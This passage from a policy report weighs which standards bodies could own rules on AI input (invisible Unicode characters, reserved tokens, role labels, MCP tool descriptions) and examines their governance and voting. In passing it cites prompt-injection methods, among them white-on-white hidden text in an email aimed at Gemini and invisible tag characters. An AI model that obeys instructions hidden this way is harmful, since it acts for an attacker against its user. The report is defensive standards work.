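| Normalization | Yes, with published test data | Almost none for NFC; NFKC changes exponents | The mapping step for domain names |
| Reserved tokens | No common rule, but one would be easy to write and test | Changes to applications that build a conversation as one string | Language tags with their own characters |
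| Role labels | For the label, one is possible; for the model's obedience, only a measured rate | Instruction files and other delegated tasks | Separate units in Unicode's source code standard |
| Tool names | Yes, as a recommendation in MCP | Names in non-Latin scripts | ASCII domain names |
| Tool descriptions and annotations | Not for their truth; possible for characters and changes | Repeated approvals after updates | Mozilla's list of trusted domains |
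| What the user sees | No common rule; possible for hidden and reordering characters | Cluttered text and careless approvals | Browser display policies |
| Permitted actions | No common rule; possible for each tool call | Less autonomy for the agent | Registries that restrict who may own a name |
| Instructions in plain words | No | Any list of banned phrases would block honest text | Deceptive domain names in plain ASCII |

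## Which organization could own a standard for AI input

Software could already check whether AI products follow rules on accepted characters, reserved tokens and approval screens, but no organisation publishes such rules together for these products. An organisation that owned the standard would have to write it, keep the test data current and settle disputes about what the rules mean. Several bodies have started closely related work on AI agents, but each knows only part of the problem.

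### What an owner needs

Six qualities matter, and the history of domain names shows what can go wrong when a body lacks one of them.

| Quality | An episode in which it was missing |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the layer | The IETF's last complete review of new characters covers Unicode 12.0, six major versions ago |
| Implementers taking part | Browser vendors passed over IDNA2008 and followed the Unicode Consortium's mapping, which kept existing links working |
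| A means of checking compliance | Mozilla accepted Verisign's mistaken assurance about .com |
| Speed | Three attempts to settle the status of one Arabic letter had failed by 2018, four years after the dispute began |
| Openness to those who bear the cost | Two mistakes about East Asian text in Mozilla's first draft rule would have hidden about 15,000 names |
| Authority that others accept | The Polish registry denied that Mozilla had any right to set rules for .pl |

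These qualities conflict. A small committee decides quickly partly because most of the people it affects aren't there to object, while a body that admits everyone may never finish. For AI input, checking probably matters most, because outsiders usually see only a model's replies.

### The Unicode Consortium

The Unicode Consortium knows characters better than any other candidate, and any filter would rely on its property data. It also works fast, having clarified its rules on variation selectors in less than eleven months. It publishes test files for normalization and could do the same for invisible characters, but it leaves product testing to others.

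Very few organisations make the Unicode Consortium's decisions. Its *Unicode® Technical Group Procedures* (2024) gives a full member one vote and a supporting member half a vote. Associate members may take part in discussion but cannot vote. The quorum is half the votes of the members that attended at least three of the last five meetings.

In April 2026 the Unicode Consortium had eight full and four supporting members, with ten votes between them. Only Adobe, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley attended regularly. According to the minutes, all five were represented that month, Adobe by proxy, with 4.5 votes in total and a quorum of 2.25. So two of the companies and Berkeley, with 2.5 votes, could have changed the Unicode Standard. If the quorum had been half of all ten votes, the April meeting could not have decided anything.

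The committee rarely counts votes. The chair asks whether any voting delegate objects, and if none does, the proposal passes. The committee made its April decision on variation selectors this way. A delegate who objects can call for a vote if another organisation seconds the motion, and the side with more votes wins. A delegate can also ask to postpone a new proposal until the next meeting. A member that loses may appeal to a group made up of the chief executive, the chief technical officer and the committee chairs, and then to the board, but outsiders may not appeal.

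The same five organisations were represented in January 2021, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 166*. The quorum was then five, so a single absence would have stopped all decisions. The current rule lets the committee keep working when members are absent, but it hides the number of absences. Membership has also fallen. Amazon, Bloomberg and Netflix were on the Consortium's list of voting members in October 2025 but were gone by April. Amazon's cloud division had published the most detailed advice on filtering tag characters. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is a voting member.

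Votes are a poor measure of influence, however, because working groups draft nearly everything the committee adopts, and they include outside experts who often know more about a script than any voting member does. Anyone may also comment on a draft. Having so few voters is a bigger problem for the standard's authority than for its quality, since a developer in Jakarta or Tehran might reasonably ask why four American companies decide which invisible characters a chatbot may receive.

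The Consortium's remit is also limited to characters. Its experts rejected the 2025 proposal for AI control characters as markup that belongs elsewhere, and they would presumably object to role labels and tool descriptions for the same reason.

### The IETF

The IETF has started several groups on AI, but none deals with the text that a model reads. In January 2025 it chartered one to help publishers state their preferences to AI crawlers, according to the group's chairs (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2025, *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers*). In October 2025 it announced Web Bot Auth, a group on how automated clients can prove their identity to websites (*WG Action*, 2025). A March 2026 session listed by the Internet Society aimed to coordinate work on agent-to-agent communication with efforts at W3C, the mobile phone standards body 3GPP and the Linux Foundation.

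The closest the IETF has come to addressing prompt injection is a draft that a participant submitted in November 2025 (IETF, 2025). It proposes that protocol specifications include a section of "agent considerations", with guidance on how an agent can safely interpret the protocol, and it recommends highlighting the security risks most relevant to prompt injection. The IETF has not adopted the draft. If it did, designers of new protocols would at least have to ask which of their fields an attacker could fill with instructions.

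At the IETF's Vienna meeting on 23 July 2026, engineers from Nokia, China Mobile, Huawei, Cisco and Alibaba proposed a larger effort, a working group on protocols for agents. The group would design a session layer that sits below protocols such as MCP and keeps track of a long exchange across voice, text and file transfers. In their example, a traveller tells an agent to cancel the hotel but keep the flight, and the message has to reach every agent working on the booking. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) give the results of a show of hands.

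| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

More than 200 people answered the question on forming a group, compared with five organisations at a Unicode meeting. The count was not binding, because the IETF confirms consensus on its mailing lists, which are open to people who did not attend. The answers also show the weakness of an open process. Most people wanted to form the group, but most also thought its proposed scope was wrong, and three times as many offered to write or review documents as to build the result. One of the proposers cautioned that "correct" should not be confused with "complete", so some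 of the 124 who thought the scope was wrong may have wanted a broader one.

Several objections from Vienna also apply to AI input. Santosh Pallagatti pointed out that MCP already manages sessions at scale and asked why its developers would rebuild it on an IETF protocol. Mark Nottingham asked why the protocol should manage context when the programs at each end could do so. The same question applies to a character filter, because it runs inside an application and needs no agreement with the sender. Stephen Farrell suggested waiting until others had a working proof of concept and then filling the gaps.

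The draft charter also excluded the "behavioral security" of AI agents, which seems to include whether an agent obeys a stranger's email. Altanai Bisht objected that a protocol could at least carry signals that help applications detect misuse. Suresh Krishnan, one of the proposers, expected the IETF's OAuth group to decide how to express what an agent is authorized to do. OAuth lets a user give one program limited access to an account on another.

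Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that identity was again a main theme at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. It came up in two existing groups and in a new session on tracing what agents do on someone's behalf. This work could support the rule that an agent's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading, since software has to know who the writer is to apply that rule. It would not help with the contents of the text.

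The IETF is therefore a good owner for standards on identity and permissions. Its earlier rules on characters are also sound, but it is a doubtful owner for a character standard because it has too few people to keep those rules up to date.

### The web's standards bodies and MCP's foundation

W3C, which develops many of the web's standards, has an AI Agent Protocol Community Group. The group met at W3C's annual conference in November 2025, according to W3C's *public-agentprotocol@w3.org from November 2025 by subject* (2025). The same month, someone on its mailing list was looking for one more supporter for a proposed group on "semantic" communication between agents. Anyone can start a community group with a handful of supporters, and community group reports are not W3C standards.

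Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla maintain the HTML standard through WHATWG. The standard already partly defines what a reader sees. Its innerText property, which scripts on web pages use, returns roughly the text that a page displays and leaves out elements that the page hides completely. It still returns white text on a white background, the trick that 0din researchers used on Gemini in an email. A browsing agent could use a stricter version to identify the text a person could have read. WHATWG is the best placed candidate to write that rule, because its members build the software that lays out the page.

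The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, hosts MCP. It is the natural owner of a standard for tool names, descriptions and annotations because the developers who write the MCP specification also ship the software. The specification already has binding rules on characters in web headers. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* lists a framework for extensions among the three most important changes in the July 2026 revision.

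The foundation could first publish a rule on invisible characters through the extensions framework, see which legitimate tools it breaks, and only then move it into the core specification. The main objection is that companies that sell agents run the project, and they gain from connecting more tools. MCP requires servers to "sanitize" their output but doesn't specify how, which suggests that safety rules have had less attention than connections.

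### ISO, the European bodies and NIST

ISO and the IEC, the two main international standards organisations, cover AI through SC 42, a subcommittee of JTC 1. Countries vote through their national standards bodies, so SC 42's standards carry more weight with governments than an industry group's documents do. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how a company manages its AI work, and auditors can certify companies against it. This gives SC 42 the strongest system of checking among these bodies, but an audit of management does not show whether an agent's filter removes tag characters.

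ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) reported that its May meeting in São Paulo had ordered a survey of its committees and national bodies on future topics, open from 29 June to 21 August. Respondents could nominate AI input. Adoption would be slow. The main working group of SC 2, JTC 1's committee on character sets, meets once a year, and a decision it made in 2026 forced the Unicode Consortium to withdraw the Chisoi script after the Consortium had prepared the data. According to the Consortium's July minutes, Ken Whistler called such late removals highly disruptive.

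In Europe, JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. Once the EU has formally recognised these standards, a company that follows them is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duties. No other candidate can offer that. But JTC 21 missed its original deadline of April 2025 and writes for many kinds of AI system at once, so it is unlikely to maintain a list of code points, though it could refer to someone else's. ETSI, Europe's telecommunications standards body, was faster and published baseline security requirements for AI systems in 2025. These are general principles, such as securing the supply chain, and two companies could satisfy them with different filters.

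NIST, the US standards agency, has asked the public how to secure AI agents. It has no power to regulate AI companies, but it is good at measurement. Independent laboratories test encryption products under a programme that NIST runs with the Canadian government, and US agencies buying such products must choose ones that pass. A similar programme could check a filter against a published file, or measure how often a model obeys text labelled as untrusted. NIST would need someone else's rule on characters to test against, so it would be better suited to running the tests than to owning the standard.

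OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, and MITRE should keep cataloguing threats. OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models puts prompt injection first, and MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods includes invisible Unicode. These lists give developers a common vocabulary and help security teams set priorities, but they do not define correct behaviour, so no product can conform to them. An entry can also attribute a flaw to the wrong party, as when MITRE filed Trojan Source against the Unicode specification.

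### The AI laboratories

AI laboratories know the most about tokens and role labels because they design both. OpenAI has published its own message format and order of authority, and several companies filter tag characters without specifying publicly what they remove. A laboratory can change its own rules in a day, but its competitors have no reason to follow them.

AI developers have so far agreed as a group on who is responsible for safeguards, but not on methods. An issue brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, divides the safeguards for agents among four groups. Model developers have "ongoing work to do" against prompt injection. Companies that deploy agents can run them in closed environments, limit their privileges, keep logs, and validate inputs and outputs. The other two groups are tool suppliers and the outside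 parties that agents deal with, such as shops.

The division is sensible, but an application developer who wants to validate inputs still does not know which characters to reject. The Forum could fill the gap for reserved tokens with little effort. Its members could jointly state that outside text must never produce a reserved token, and publish the strings to test. They would be setting a rule for themselves and would not need to agree on a format.

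### One owner, several, or none yet

There are four main answers to the question of ownership, and the history of Unicode offers an episode for and against each.

| Answer | Episode in its favour | Episode against it |
|---|---|---|
| One owner for every layer | The Consortium clarified its own rule on variation selectors within a year | Compilers and editors, not the Consortium, had to fix the flaw that MITRE filed against Unicode |
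| Ownership split by layer, with formal liaison | The C++ committee adopted the Consortium's advice on names in source code | The IETF and the Consortium never resolved their dispute over combining characters in domain names |
| Vendors first, standards later | Rust, GCC and several editors had defences against Trojan Source before the Consortium wrote its standard | Mozilla's list of trusted domains left registries to bargain with a single browser vendor |
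| Regulators set outcomes, standards bodies choose methods | ICANN's contracts made the IETF's rules binding on registries | C2PA cited the EU's AI Act as its reason for misusing variation selectors |

The argument for one owner is that the layers interact. A filter can fail because of how another layer stores text, as AWS found with Java. A single body could publish one test that starts with an email and ends at the approval screen. But no existing body has expertise in every layer, and a new one would need the laboratories, the browser vendors and the Consortium to give up decisions they now make. If the Consortium took on the whole job, 2.25 votes would be enough for a quorum on matters far outside its expertise.

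Splitting ownership by layer largely follows what the bodies already do. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, surveyed the two organisations' AI work in October and found less direct duplication than she thought people would expect. The chairs of the IETF's Vienna session said their group could coordinate with related efforts but "cannot direct" them.

Each body can finish its own part without anyone making sure the parts fit together. Liaison between bodies often depends on one or two people. Robin Leroy edited the advice that the C++ committee adopted, reported its decision to the Consortium, and planned to take the same change to the C committee. *Agent Communication Protocols*, the request for the IETF's Vienna session, expected coordination with open-source projects "by way of common participants".

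Liaison does not guarantee agreement either. At the Consortium's July 2026 meeting, the committee tightened its rule on the zero width non-joiner in Arabic script to bar combining marks between the non-joiner and the next letter. Asmus Freytag, who reports to the committee on the IETF, noted that this departed from the IETF's rule. The committee went ahead and asked him to write a sentence explaining that its rule is the stricter one. A developer who has to satisfy both rules can follow the Consortium's, but will reject some domain names that the IETF allows.

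A joint agency would be a firmer arrangement. An ISO/IEC draft of June 2025 proposed one to maintain the international character standard, with two voting members from the Unicode Consortium, two from the group that prepares Chinese characters, and seats for SC 2. The details have since changed, and the parties were still discussing the proposal in July 2026. Peter Constable expected the agency to align the two schedules, but noted that the Consortium would then have to wait for the agency's vote before assigning characters to a version. A joint agency for AI input would cause similar delays, which would be worth accepting only for the few rules that two bodies must share, such as the list of invisible characters.

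If vendors go first, they find out what breaks, as Mozilla did when it tried its display rule on 900,000 real names, and a committee that waits can standardize something that works. Farrell made this argument in Vienna. Meanwhile, though, customers have to deal with the differences between vendors, as companies that built on Claude did with hidden text. Early choices also tend to last. Chat formats already differ in ways that no vendor will want to undo, which is a reason to settle the rule on reserved tokens soon and leave role labels open for longer.

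Regulators can give implementers a reason to comply, which almost none of the standards bodies in this history could do. They can also set a goal that still applies when message formats change. But a law can take effect before anyone has a sound way to obey it, as C2PA's scheme for plain text showed.

Legal duties can also make a document seem more binding than it is. Constable told the July meeting that people had wrongly presented a draft standard, from a joint group of SC 42 and ISO's committee on language, as required by the AI Act. A regulator would face a harder problem with prompt injection, because nobody can yet say what rate of obeying hidden instructions is low enough. A duty to publish test results would be easier to enforce than a duty to resist attack.

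Split ownership has the strongest case of the four options, mainly because the knowledge is already divided. It could also be combined with the others. Vendors could go first on tokens, where no standards body has expertise, and a regulator could later refer to the Consortium's list of characters, as ICANN referred to the IETF's rules. Split ownership would still require someone to test the layers together, and no body has offered to do that.

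### People with little say

A character filter would mainly burden people who write in scripts that need invisible characters, such as Persian and Sinhala, and they have little formal power anywhere. Of the 4.5 votes held by regular attendees at the Unicode Consortium, four companies hold 4, and Berkeley, which has a long-running project to encode minority scripts, holds the remaining half vote. India's information technology ministry and the state of Tamil Nadu are supporting members, but neither attends regularly, though the ministry took part on the second day of the January 2026 meeting, according to the minutes. SIL, an organisation that works on minority languages, is an associate member and can speak but not vote.

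The committee is aware of the problem. In April, Ken Lunde's group proposed to temporarily stop accepting new Chinese characters directly from the public and let national standards bodies handle them. Roozbeh Pournader worried that this would shut out people with no access to a national body. Lunde answered that there had been unusually many proposals, that national bodies were more open than before, and that no one submitting characters had objected. His reasons were good, but the people with the least access are also the least likely to submit characters.

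ISO's system would not obviously serve these users better. It gives Iran or Sri Lanka the same vote as the United States, but speakers of a minority language depend on their government to raise the matter. The IETF is open to anyone, but participants need to follow long technical discussions in English.

A company that offers its model only through its own service can remove tag characters there. The maker of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, can't do this because other people choose the software that runs it. A standard that required filtering at the programming interface would not cover people who run models on their own machines, and one that required an expensive certificate would favour the largest companies. A rule that the tokenizer or the program running the model can apply would suit both kinds of maker. Alibaba, which releases open-weight models, was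 among the proposers in Vienna, but it is a large company.

Free test data would probably help small developers more than the right to attend meetings, since few of them can send someone to a standards committee four times a year. The test data would need clear terms of use, though. In July 2026, Freytag told the Consortium that ICANN had just released data on similar-looking strings, which would be interesting to compare with the confusables file. The ICANN data appeared to come without terms of use, so even the Consortium could not be sure what it was allowed to do with the data.
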